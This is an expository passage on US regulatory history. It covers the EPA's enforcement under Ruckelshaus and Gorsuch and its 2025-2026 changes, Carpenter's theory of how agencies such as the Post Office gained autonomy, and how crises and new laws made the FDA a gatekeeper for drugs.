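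Ruckelshaus got the EPA job partly by luck. Hansler had a friend at *Newsweek* float his name, and Attorney General John Mitchell recommended him to Nixon after two other candidates had declined. Nixon admired industrialists and distrusted environmentalists, and he used to lecture Ruckelshaus about the "crazies" in the agency. Nixon probably did not want a tough regulator, which makes the appointment unusually informative about a first leader's own influence. But the public and much of Congress did want one, so another administrator would also have faced pressure to act.

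Ruckelshaus wanted to show the public that government could respond to its concerns. He also wanted goals that were concrete but would not run out. He thought NASA's goal had been too narrow, because the agency did not know what to do after reaching the moon, and that the goals of the antipoverty office Nixon later tried to close had been too vague to measure. Lawsuits against polluters were visible, and staff could count them.

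### The first cases

A week after taking office, Ruckelshaus told a meeting of big-city mayors that the EPA was serving notices giving Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland 180 days to stop violating water quality standards. Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, accused him of a political attack on cities run by Democrats. Ruckelshaus (1988) later recalled in *Environmental Regulation* that the agency had "filed suit" against the three cities, but Williams's history describes only notices. Ruckelshaus preferred to use the courts as a last resort.

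Ruckelshaus soon found that milder methods weren't enough. The EPA sent 152 cases to the Justice Department in its first year, mostly about water, and relied on an 1899 rivers and harbors law while Congress worked on a stronger one. In its first two months it brought five times as many enforcement actions as its predecessors had in any similar period, according to *The Environmental Protection Agency: Asking the Wrong Questions* (1990), by Marc Landy, Marc Roberts and Stephen Thomas, as quoted by the Cato Institute. The EPA had inherited its laws and much of its staff, so the increase is good evidence that the new agency and its leadership mattered.

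A case against Armco Steel tested whether the EPA would stand up to the White House. In September 1971 a federal judge ordered Armco to stop discharging waste into the Houston Ship Channel, where it had been dumping more than half a ton of toxic chemicals a day. The company complained to Nixon and warned that 300 people would lose their jobs. A White House aide pressed John Quarles, the EPA's enforcement chief, to propose a 60-day delay. Quarles telephoned the EPA's regional staff while another aide listened in, and they told him that Armco had planned the layoffs before the agency acted. The dispute was deadlocked until the *Washington Star* revealed that Armco had contributed to Nixon's campaign. Armco then agreed to install treatment equipment that met EPA guidelines. Quarles had held firm, but he might well have lost if the newspaper had not reported the contribution.

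Ruckelshaus gave lawyers a central place by putting standards, enforcement and legal advice under one assistant administrator. He also had authority to hire 2,000 people and recruited quickly. Critics later portrayed these recruits as zealots. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, reports that the agency did attract some zealots, but most had left by the late 1970s because the dominant culture still came from the older agencies.

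### The DDT decision

The debate over the insecticide DDT shows how an administrator could break with inherited staff. In January 1971 a federal appeals court told Ruckelshaus to start canceling DDT's registration and to consider an immediate suspension of its use. After a 60-day review he declined to suspend it. The entomologists who advised him had come from the Agriculture Department and had earlier supported its claim that DDT was not an imminent hazard.

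The agency then held months of hearings, and the examiner concluded in April 1972 that DDT's essential uses should continue. Ruckelshaus overruled him that June and banned almost all remaining uses in the United States. DDT lingered in the environment and built up in wildlife, and some studies suggested it might cause cancer in people. Williams thinks the decision set a precedent for protecting health when the evidence is uncertain, even at some economic cost. It also strengthened the agency's activist image, though several states had already banned DDT and the public strongly opposed its use.

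### What enforcement gained and what it cost

Ruckelshaus thought the EPA would achieve nothing without public support, and early enforcement helped win it. Industrialists who expected environmentalism to fade were useful opponents for this purpose. Golden, drawing on Landy, Roberts and Thomas and on Alfred Marcus's *Promise and Performance* (1980), adds that this approach set the EPA apart from older regulators, which critics considered captives of industry.

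Marcus also describes the integrated approach to pollution that the EPA promised but never carried out. Landy, Roberts and Thomas argue that the agency's leaders too rarely asked which risks deserved the most attention or helped the public understand the trade-offs.

Ruckelshaus's own recollections support part of this criticism. Within about three months he doubted all his original assumptions, including that scientists knew which pollutants were harmful and at what levels. He received the first air quality standards three or four days before the deadline, with six feet of supporting documents. They had little science behind them and almost no economic analysis. He later created a staff to analyze costs. But when he reviewed the standard for airborne particles in the 1980s, he was dismayed to find that much of the health evidence still came from the same studies.

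Enforcement contributed to these weaknesses, but so did Congress, which had set the deadlines and kept giving the agency more work than it would fund. A more patient administrator would still have had to issue air standards in early 1971.

Ruckelshaus's focus on corporate polluters may have harmed public understanding. He began with water partly because people could easily picture a big company poisoning a river, whereas much of the smog in cities came from their own cars. In 1973 the EPA proposed a parking surcharge for Los Angeles that would have reached $450 a year for each of more than 90,000 downtown spaces. Business and labor leaders protested together, and the agency backed down.

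### Gorsuch tests the staff

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, promising to relieve industry of regulation. His EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch (later Anne Burford), shared this aim and supported deep cuts to the agency's budget. Golden reports that its operating budget fell from $1.35 billion in fiscal 1981 to $1.04 billion in fiscal 1983. Gorsuch wasn't solely responsible. The White House budget office began the cuts before the Senate confirmed her, according to a reviewer of a report by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental policy.

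Gorsuch reorganized the enforcement office three times in twelve months, and once abolished it and scattered its staff. Some attorneys had nothing to do while their files sat in boxes, and a former official estimated that at least six months of work were lost because of the confusion. Golden could not establish whether she meant to stop enforcement, centralize control or improve efficiency. Political appointees also kept "hit lists" of career staff to transfer, demote or fire. One attorney who missed a mandatory retreat had to write an essay on who the EPA's clients were. He answered that they were the public, and received a reprimand.

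Golden interviewed 21 high-ranking career officials and found that they mostly cooperated with the appointees, which suggests that the founding culture had not made staff willing to defend enforcement at any cost. The head of the noise office closed it as ordered and found other jobs for all his staff, though he thought the results were tragic. Enforcement attorneys intensely disliked their bosses but carried out the policy of slowing down. More people left that office than left others, but they blamed the way appointees treated them more than the policy. Many officials "hunkered down" and waited for the appointees to go.

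Golden's interviews took place years later, and officials who were proud of their professionalism had reason to play down any leaks. She also warns that lower-level and regional staff may have behaved differently, and three mid-level employees did. One of them, a hazardous waste specialist named Hugh Kaufman, gave documents to *The New York Times* and testified before Congress. His disclosures helped start the investigations that led to Gorsuch's resignation in March 1983. Most of the senior officials Golden interviewed looked down on him, and some thought he had damaged the EPA's reputation as much as Gorsuch had.

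So the culture did little to stop Gorsuch directly, and the agency's recovery depended on Congress, the press and a few people their colleagues shunned. The pollution laws also survived. Reagan worked through appointments and budgets, and passed up the chance to rewrite the Clean Air Act when it was due for renewal. According to *Environmental Law in the Trump Administration*, the public backlash led Congress to strengthen environmental laws considerably during the 1980s.

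### The founder comes back

Ruckelshaus returned in May 1983 on condition that he could choose his own team. When he visited the regional offices and asked who had worked for the EPA from the beginning, sometimes up to two-thirds of the audience stood up. He promised to increase enforcement, opened meetings to career staff and promoted someone from a hit list. One former official rated relations between career staff and appointees at 1 out of 10 under Gorsuch and 8 under Ruckelshaus.

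The quick recovery suggests that the staff still had the skills and habits of the 1970s and only needed permission to use them. But their enthusiasm doesn't prove that enforcement mattered most to them. Ruckelshaus also introduced formal risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a pollutant does so that officials can weigh the harm against the cost of controlling it. In a case in Tacoma, Washington, he accepted some remaining cancer risk from a plant that provided 800 jobs. This was a departure from the agency's early approach, but none of the officials Golden interviewed complained about it. They seem to have cared more about a fair hearing and respect for their expertise than about keeping a particular policy.

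Ruckelshaus could not restore everything. He lost a fight with the White House budget director over acid rain. The EPA's enforcement staff were still spread across the program offices in 1992, when the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the agency's enforcement. Bringing them together would have meant reassigning nearly 400 people at headquarters and more than 3,000 in the regions.

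### Research, enforcement and legal authority in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has gone further than Gorsuch did. In 2025 it eliminated the Office of Research and Development, the successor to one of Ruckelshaus's three original functional divisions, and put a smaller science office inside the administrator's office. No organic statute protected the research office. The 1970 plan let the administrator assign the agency's work as he saw fit, which helped Ruckelshaus build the EPA quickly but also made it easier for a successor to remove parts of it.

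Congress has protected the agency's budget better than its staff. The administration proposed cutting the budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.82 billion, only slightly less than the year before. The Congressional Research Service puts staffing at about 12,500 for 2027, lower than at any time in the previous decade, when it peaked at more than 18,000.

Enforcement policy has changed without any new law. Manko, Gold, Katcher & Fox's *EPA Enforcement In 2026 Expected To Be Heavily Influenced By Pritzlaff Memo* (2026) covers instructions that the acting head of enforcement issued on December 5, 2025. This "compliance first" policy emphasizes speed and encourages companies to find and fix their own violations. The National Law Review expects some companies to get narrower settlements as a result. The policy may not break with the past, since Ruckelshaus also gave polluters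 time to comply before he went to court. But he then made 152 referrals in a year, and a similar record under the new policy would be the best evidence that the early posture has survived.

In February 2026, the EPA also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars. Career staff couldn't prevent this. A later administrator could hire scientists and bring more cases, but could not easily restore the finding if the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover these gases.

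Rules that staff have completed can be harder to remove. In November 2025, the agency's new leaders asked a federal appeals court to strike down its 2024 standard for fine particles, but the court upheld the standard, the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports. The scientific record that staff had built probably helped, but only because a statute let judges review it.

Another recovery like the one in 1983 would be harder. The agency was weakened when Ruckelshaus returned, but many of its original staff still worked there, and Congress and the public were angry about what had happened to it. Since then, the research office has closed and many experienced people have left. Political support is also less reliable because, as *Seeds of Dissensus* (2026) argues, the broad agreement on environmental protection never fully recovered after Reagan's first appointees disrupted it.

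## How agencies earn the freedom to act on their own judgment

Some agencies, unlike the EPA's staff under Anne Gorsuch, have had a lot of leverage over politicians. In the early twentieth century, officials in the Post Office and Agriculture departments won several programs that Congress had at first refused. The Interior Department had little such success, even though it controlled vast public lands and billions of dollars in pensions. Carpenter's 2001 book, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, tries to explain the difference.

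### Preferences, capacity and reputation

In Carpenter's theory, an agency needs three things to become autonomous. Its officials must have aims that differ from those of politicians and organized interests. They need the capacity to act on those aims, which takes talented staff who can plan and run programs. They also need a reputation, among people in several different networks, for providing something valuable that nobody else can.

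If another body could do an agency's job equally well, politicians could turn to that body instead. An agency whose supporters all belong to one party or industry ends up serving that group. A coalition of, say, doctors, farmers and women's clubs is much harder for a party leader to break up.

Officials usually start with a small experiment rather than a large program. They publicize the results, and people who benefit ask for more. Officials then use their contacts in professions, the press and reform groups to find more allies. Eventually, members of Congress who vote no have to explain to several groups of voters why they can't have a program that works elsewhere. Politicians may give way because they don't want to lose a service the public values or because the coalition could hurt them at the next election, and some come to want the program themselves.

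Carpenter gives most of the credit to mid-level officials, such as bureau and division chiefs. They often stayed long enough to learn from an experiment and build alliances, while the political appointees above them came and went. Harvey Wiley, the chief of Agriculture's chemistry bureau, campaigned for a national food and drug law for twenty years. By the time Congress passed it in 1906, more than 100 organizations supported him, including the American Medical Association and the Women's Christian Temperance Union.

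### Comparing three departments

Carpenter followed the three departments from 1862 to 1928. Each began at least a generation before 1900 and kept its name and core work throughout. He left out the military and the State Department because the Constitution gives presidents more authority over foreign policy. He drew on more than 50,000 pages of documents and on data about more than 7,000 civil servants. Earlier scholars had mostly studied the bureaucracy through laws, presidents and court decisions.

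The comparison weakens several simpler explanations of why some agencies gained autonomy. Agriculture was the government's leading scientific department, but few postal officials had scientific or professional credentials. The Post Office was enormous, while Agriculture was one of the smallest departments. Interior's strong presence in the West and the countryside should have won it more rural support than it had. Carpenter also doubts that merit hiring, which Congress introduced in 1883, was enough to free an agency from politics, since presidents still chose department heads and Congress could still write restrictive laws.

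### How farmers got their mail delivered

The Post Office seemed a poor candidate for autonomy because its local offices ran largely on habit and it was at the center of party politics. Carpenter's *State Building through Reputation Building* (2000) argues that the nineteenth-century party system would have been inconceivable without the Post Office.

City residents had received mail at home since 1863. In 1890, 41 million rural Americans, 65% of the population, still had to collect their mail or pay someone to bring it (Wells 2025, *Rural Free Delivery*). Most went to a general store whose owner was also the postmaster. Members of Congress chose these postmasters, about 77,000 in all, and expected political help in return. Home delivery would take away the stores' customers and eventually many of the postmaster jobs, so Congress had good reason to resist it.

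Postmaster General John Wanamaker, who owned a department store, met with farm groups and urged farmers to petition Congress. In 1891 Congress gave him $10,000 for a trial. By the following April, 40 of the 46 trial offices had increased their revenue. He then asked for $6 million, but Congress gave him another $10,000. His successor, Wilson Bissell, opposed the program and refused to spend the money.

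August Machen, the superintendent of free delivery, ran more small trials after Bissell resigned in 1895. The decisive trial was in Carroll County, Maryland, in 1899. The department closed 63 of the county's 94 post offices, ended 33 private mail contracts, and used 26 carriers and four postal wagons instead. Postal revenue in the county rose by 23% during the year, and the experiment had a net cost of $236.

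Communities that wanted a route had to petition their representative, and each route had to serve at least 100 households on roads passable all year. The department's policy was to close any post office that duplicated a route, so members of Congress had to choose between their postmasters and the farmers. One congressman feared he could not "outlive the resentment" of postmasters who lost their income. But the number of routes grew from 1,259 in 1900 to 39,277 in 1908, and by 1920 rural carriers with civil service protection had replaced almost half the old patronage postmasters.

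Success with rural delivery helped the department win other programs that Wanamaker had wanted. Officials promoted postal savings accounts to immigrants who distrusted private banks, and they joined welfare reformers, journalists and farm groups to beat the bankers' associations in 1910. Retailers delayed parcel post for ten years, but in 1912 Congress approved it and gave the postmaster general unprecedented power to set prices.

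The department's reputation was somewhat better than its rural program deserved. The department's deficit had disappeared by 1911, but according to Wells, Carpenter attributes this to savings on city mail. Nationally, rural delivery cost far more than it brought in, despite the promising result in Carroll County.

### Did Congress give way, or did it get what it wanted?

The political scientists Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald think Congress had much more control. Wells reports that they found new Republican members who had beaten Democratic incumbents in 1898 got 11 times as many routes as new Democrats who had beaten Republicans. If Republicans wanted routes to win elections, they may simply have let a friendly department hand them out.

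The timing also fits this explanation. Democrats won the House in 1890 and refused to expand a program closely associated with Wanamaker, a prominent Republican fundraiser. Large appropriations began only after Republicans won the presidency and both houses in 1896. In between, Congress kept increasing funding for trials that the department's political heads did not want to run.

In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a reply to Kernell, Carpenter disagrees with him partly over who created the demand. He argues that Wanamaker prompted the first wave of petitions in 1891, and that their number rose sharply only after Machen and a colleague required them for new routes in 1898. He also argues that Bissell refused to act because Congress had offered too little money to make the program worthwhile.

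The department probably created much of the pressure on Congress, but it also yielded to party interests when deciding who got mail first. It is hard to tell whether the department was acting on its own judgment or obeying the majority in Congress once both wanted the same thing.

An open conflict between the Post Office and elected politicians provides better evidence. The Post Office had enforced a law against mailing pornography since 1873, with support from prohibitionists, vice-suppression societies and doctors who opposed abortion. After 1905, President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn this power against their political opponents, but postal officials refused.

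### Why Interior failed

Civil War pensions gave the Interior Department grateful beneficiaries in every state and social class. But congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, a veterans' organization, controlled the department's access to them. On pensions, the department mostly had to do what these two groups wanted, and nobody took up its proposal to centralize the system.

In 1902 Congress gave the Interior Department a second chance, with more than $100 million to spend largely as it chose on irrigating dry land in the West. Its Reclamation Service squandered the money within about ten years. Congress then required outside review of every project and tightened its control over spending. By then Interior had also lost the national forests to Pinchot's bureau.

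It is hard to attribute this record, or the better records of the other two departments, to how the departments were founded. The Post Office and Agriculture gained their autonomy decades after they began, as a new generation of officials with different skills and a different view of what their bureaus should do slowly reshaped them.

Carpenter's work also complicates the theories of Moe and of McCubbins and colleagues, which concentrate on the bargain that creates an agency. He cites a count of laws from 1947 to 1992 in which 79% of delegations of power went to existing agencies. Those agencies had allies and reputations, and could try to influence the terms of the delegation.

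### Autonomy is more than discretion

Discretion is the leeway an agency has within a given area of decision, usually because a statute allows it. The Reclamation Service had wide discretion in 1902 but soon lost much of it. Rural delivery shows how an agency can start with little discretion and persuade Congress to grant more.

Many scholars use the two terms interchangeably, which Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon criticize in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*. They define an autonomous agency as one that forms its own goals and has the capacity to achieve them. Its staff must broadly share the goals and must arrive at them through a process that could have led the staff to disagree with politicians. Its capacity depends on resources such as money, skilled people and legal authority, and on how easily outsiders can block or reverse its actions or punish it. An agency that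 ignores Congress but obeys an industry is therefore not very autonomous.

They also object to two features of Carpenter's definition. It requires an agency's preferences to differ from those of politicians, so an agency would lose its autonomy as soon as it persuaded politicians to agree with it. It also includes a reputation across many networks, which they argue may help an agency gain autonomy but isn't part of what autonomy is. They cite research on the Army's topographical engineers, who gained considerable freedom in the early nineteenth century by controlling information about the little-known West but lost it when the political climate changed.

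Caughey and colleagues propose dozens of possible measures, including:

- the share of political appointees on the staff, and the share of leaders who rose from within
- how long employees stay, and whether they share a sense of the agency's mission
- the range of sources from which the agency gets information
- the proportion of its budget requests that legislators approve
- how often courts or politicians reverse its policies

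Kaufman's Forest Service would do very well on the first two. The last is especially easy to misread, because an agency that never tries anything controversial will rarely be overruled. More generally, an agency that always obeys can look like one that nobody dares to challenge. Caughey and colleagues therefore also recommend case studies in which the agency and a powerful politician want different things.

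### Objections to the theory

Carpenter studied a small sample, three departments in one country, and knew which ones had succeeded before explaining why. The study is stronger than most with three cases, because each department ran several programs with different results. But all of this happened while newspapers and national associations were growing quickly, and officials today may not find allies in the same way.

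Reputation is also hard to measure separately from success. Much of the evidence that an agency was widely admired comes from the support it received in fights it won. If it had lost, a historian might have concluded that its reputation was weak. To avoid this, researchers need to measure reputation before the fight, perhaps from legislators' earlier speeches about the agency. Caughey and colleagues mention a recent measure that uses such speeches.

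Agency autonomy also faces a democratic objection. In *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) argue that a strong reputation makes politicians less willing to investigate an agency or restrict its powers, since its admirers may punish them. Voters then have less control over policy, even if the policy is good. An agency that builds a new coalition around its own program can also cause coalition drift and then benefit from it.

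The danger is greater when the agency is less competent than people think. Before the financial crisis of 2008, governments, banks and foreign regulators admired Britain's Financial Services Authority for its "light touch" approach. This reputation gave politicians little reason to examine its work closely. The crisis showed that the agency had badly underestimated the risks banks were taking, and the government later abolished it.

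Bertelli and Busuioc accept that reputation can serve democracy if an agency's supporters are representative of the public. Carpenter requires the support to be diverse, but diverse supporters may not be representative. The coalition behind the Post Office's censorship was diverse, but it left out the people whose mail the department seized. But members of Congress could also be unrepresentative. Those who defended patronage postmasters did not represent the farmers who wanted their mail very well.

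### Evidence from personnel records

Autonomy could plausibly improve an agency's staff, because people who care about policy may study harder and turn down better-paid jobs if they expect to have real influence. Bednar (2023) tested this idea in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* with more than 190 million federal personnel records, each covering one employee in one year.

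Bednar identified employees whose jobs involve making policy and gave 261 agencies yearly scores for their capacity to do this work. The scores combine these employees' education, length of service, pay, number and share of the agency's workforce. Agencies with higher scores tended to finish rules faster. An agency one standard deviation above average was 12% more likely than an average one to complete a pending rule at any given time.

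Agencies with more structural independence had higher capacity scores, even after Bednar controlled for their age, policy area and ideological leaning. Bednar measured independence by how much influence the president has over choosing and removing key officials and, separately, by how far the White House can review the agency's proposals. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with an increase of more than a quarter of a standard deviation in capacity.

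This kind of insulation comes largely from statutes, so the result is little evidence of whether agencies can earn autonomy through reputation. The comparison is also mainly between different agencies, so it can't establish that independence caused the difference. Congress may give independence to agencies that already need experts. It also lets several independent financial regulators pay more than the usual federal scale, which directly raises their scores.

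A 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis, which Bednar discusses, found no clear difference between independent commissions and other agencies when federal executives rated the skills of their workforces. Such ratings can reflect politics and recent scandals, but they may capture teamwork that personnel records miss. Independent agencies may have more experienced and better-educated staff without using them any better.

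Somewhat stronger causal evidence comes from Carpenter's own period. *Strengthening State Capacity* uses the gradual spread of civil service reform to post offices in more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs and handled more mail per worker. They also had less turnover and kept more people on merit. Protection from party politics seems to have improved basic service, although it didn't necessarily give these offices any say over policy.

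An agency can lose experienced staff much faster than it can replace them. In 2019 the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. The headquarters lost 34% of its employees with more than 25 years of experience, and staff told reporters that the loss slowed the bureau's work on new rules and legislation. Bednar's data end in 2021, so they don't cover the much larger departures from NASA, the EPA and other agencies in 2025.

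## How crises and new laws made the FDA a gatekeeper for medicines

The chemistry bureau that Harvey Wiley ran in the Agriculture Department later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No company can now sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, and some people want a similar gatekeeper for advanced AI models. Wiley never had this power. Congress gave it to the agency in stages, twice after a drug had killed or maimed children. FDA staff had usually begun doing part of the job before Congress endorsed it in law.

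### Policing labels

The 1906 law that Wiley had campaigned for banned adulterated and mislabeled food and drugs from interstate trade. Medicine makers had to list certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine, on the label. Wiley's chemists could examine products already on sale and recommend that prosecutors act, but nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels didn't cover false claims of a cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but to enforce the ban the government had to prove that the seller meant to defraud people.

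Wiley cared more about food than medicines. From 1902 he fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad", and the publicity helped his campaign. After 1906 he tried to drive several preservatives off the market. President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a board of outside scientists to check Wiley's findings, and the board disagreed with some of them. Wiley resigned in 1912. The staff who enforced the law became a separate unit in 1927, which was renamed the FDA in 1930.

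### The elixir and the 1938 law

By 1933 the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, wanted a much stronger law. His staff put together an exhibit of harmful products that the agency had no power to stop, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Reporters called the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors". Women's clubs, which had backed Wiley, supported the new campaign, but Congress argued over bills for five years without passing one.

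In the fall of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had checked the mixture's flavor but not its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors to track down the bottles. The inspectors could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and the sale would have been legal if the label had read "solution".

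The first bills in the campaign did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. That November, the Secretary of Agriculture sent Congress the FDA's account of the deaths, which recommended a requirement of this kind, and Congress included one in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to file an application with evidence of safety. The FDA had 60 days to object, or up to 180 if it asked for more time. If it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

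The deaths made a law possible, but FDA officials influenced its contents. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Daniel Carpenter argues that such "policy tragedies" helped pass key laws and build the agency's reputation.

### What reviewers did before Congress told them to

The 1938 act required labels to carry adequate directions for use. Within months the FDA exempted drugs that pharmacists sold only on a doctor's prescription, which in practice created a national class of prescription drugs. Congress didn't write that class into law until 1951.

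FDA reviewers also began to consider whether drugs worked. Carpenter's outline of *Reputation and Power* (2007) called the years 1947 to 1961 the "ambiguous emergence" of US drug regulation. The finished book (2010) describes how the FDA's medical officers came to think that they could not judge a drug's safety without considering its benefits. A toxic drug may be acceptable if it cures a fatal disease, and a harmless one may be dangerous if patients take it instead of something effective. By the 1950s, the officers were asking some companies for evidence that their drugs worked, although the statute mentioned only safety.

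Frances Kelsey joined these reviewers in August 1960. The next month she received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, thought the evidence was poor, and so did the chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed it with her. Whenever the 60 days were nearly over, she told Merrell its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her. After reading a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients, she asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

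In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Around 10,000 such babies were eventually born worldwide. At least 17 were born in the United States, because the law had allowed Merrell to give the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients.

Kelsey's caution probably came more from her training than from the FDA, which she had just joined. As a student in 1937, she had worked in the Chicago laboratory that identified the poison in Massengill's elixir, and she had later studied how drugs affect animal fetuses. But as a new employee, she could hold off a large company for more than a year only because her colleagues already treated an incomplete application as grounds for delay.

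Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a version of it that October. Companies now had to show "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had missed a deadline. The law also gave the FDA more control over prescription drug advertising and over human trials, for which the agency had already proposed its own rules in August.

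The requirement to show that drugs were effective came from Kefauver's complaint that people were paying high prices for useless ones. The thalidomide crisis helped pass it, although it wouldn't have prevented the crisis, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative. The requirement also fitted what reviewers were already doing.

### Four sides of reputation and three kinds of power

Carpenter's book explains the FDA's influence mainly by its reputation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book, sets out four sides of reputation:

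- **Performance:** whether the agency makes the right decisions.
- **Technical skill:** whether its staff have the knowledge and methods to make them.
- **Proper procedure:** whether it follows the steps that law and science require.
- **Moral standing:** whether it shows compassion to the people its decisions affect, and whether it is free of improper influence.

Different audiences care about different sides of the FDA's reputation, so a decision that pleases one group can hurt the agency's standing with another. If the FDA approves a cancer drug on thin evidence, for example, patients may consider the decision compassionate while statisticians object to the poor method. The general public mostly judges performance. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter says people find the agency convincing because they believe it has kept them safe.

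A good reputation supports three kinds of power. Directive power lets the FDA order a company or researcher to do something, such as change a label. Gatekeeping power lets it decide whether a drug can enter the market. Gatekeeping power also gives weight to the FDA's informal advice, because a company that ignores a reviewer's suggestion about a trial will need that reviewer's approval later. Conceptual power lets the FDA define the terms in which other people think about drugs. For example, its 1963 rules divided human testing into three phases, starting with a few people and ending with large trials. Companies, doctors and investors around the world now describe drugs by phase.

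In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, former FDA employee learninghealthadam found the book's account of conceptual power its most convincing part. This kind of power also depends least on statutes. Congress required well-controlled studies in 1962 but left the FDA to define them, and FDA staff generally took the requirement to mean at least two trials.

In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter compares this account with two rivals. If the drug industry had captured the FDA, the industry and the American Medical Association would probably not have fought so many of the agency's new powers. If the FDA simply wanted as much control as possible, it would not have been so flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer. Reputation can explain both strict and lenient periods, which makes the theory even harder to test. Thalidomide also led countries that had no regulator like Kelsey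 to regulate drugs. Britain set up a voluntary review committee in 1963 and passed a statute in 1968, and West Germany followed in 1976. The United States would therefore probably have created some kind of gatekeeper even if the FDA had been much less admired.

### Visible and hidden harm

An agency that approves drugs can err by approving one that turns out to be dangerous, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new heart drug has a 90% chance of being sound and saving 1,000 lives in the next year, and a 10% chance of having a hidden defect, saving nobody and killing 3,000 people. Another year of trials would show whether the drug is sound. On average, approving it now saves 900 lives and causes 300 deaths, so the agency should approve it.

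An official who worries about reputation may still wait. If the agency approves a defective drug, doctors can identify many of the dead, their families can testify and Congress can ask who signed the approval. If the agency delays a sound drug, 1,000 people die of heart disease, as many others do every year, and their families cannot know that the drug would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional investigation into its failure to approve a drug, although investigations of its approvals were too frequent to count.

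Critics argued that the 1962 law had made this bias very harmful. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards, and concluded that the losses to patients far outweighed the gains. The pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached Britain years before the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". He estimated that one of them, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year.

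Defenders replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too. Many of the missing drugs may also have been worthless. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before the 1962 law and by 1984 had judged nearly a third ineffective. Practolol was a poor example because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and Britain severely restricted it in the mid-1970s. But other drugs in its class proved safe enough and very useful, and Americans waited years for them. The critics were probably right that delay cost many lives, though Peltzman's figures can't show how many.

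### AIDS makes delay visible

People with AIDS in the 1980s could see that delay might kill them. They had a fatal disease with no treatment, many knew one another, and they could name the experimental drugs they wanted. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application. In the main trial, 19 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one on AZT.

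Activists wanted much broader access to unproven drugs. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters from ACT UP and other groups surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 175. Later that month the agency issued rules, which it had been working on before the protest, to speed up testing of drugs for life-threatening diseases. In 1991 it approved a second AIDS drug, ddI, partly because the drug raised patients' counts of an immune cell, without waiting for proof that it extended their lives. In 1992 it made this approach a general rule, called accelerated approval. Congress wrote a version into law five years later, so the agency's practice again came before the statute.

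In 1994 some of the same activists, who had split from ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group, asked the FDA not to approve another HIV drug early without a large trial, because patients were getting drugs without learning how well they worked.

Carpenter found evidence that AIDS was not a unique case. In his 2002 study of 450 drugs, the FDA tended to act faster when a disease had a wealthy patient organization or a lot of press coverage. This fits the reputation theory and suggests that patients with obscure diseases and poorly funded organizations waited longer.

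### User fees and the deadline study

Much of the delay occurred because the FDA had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the agency uses to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications by set dates. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the 1997 renewal shortened the target for standard drugs to 10 months and kept the target for priority drugs at 6 months.

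Reviews got faster. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the business lobby, puts the current median at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. According to the letter, about 70% of new medicines are now approved first in the United States, whereas 70% were approved first elsewhere when the law passed.

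The Chamber credits user fees with all of this. But in 2003 Carpenter and three colleagues found that extra staff had shortened reviews whether companies or taxpayers paid their salaries. If so, a staff shortage explains much of the delay that critics had blamed on excessive caution.

Others feared that deadlines would make reviewers careless. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), using approval times for new drugs since 1950. Once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. The study compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times:

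| Later problem | Odds, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
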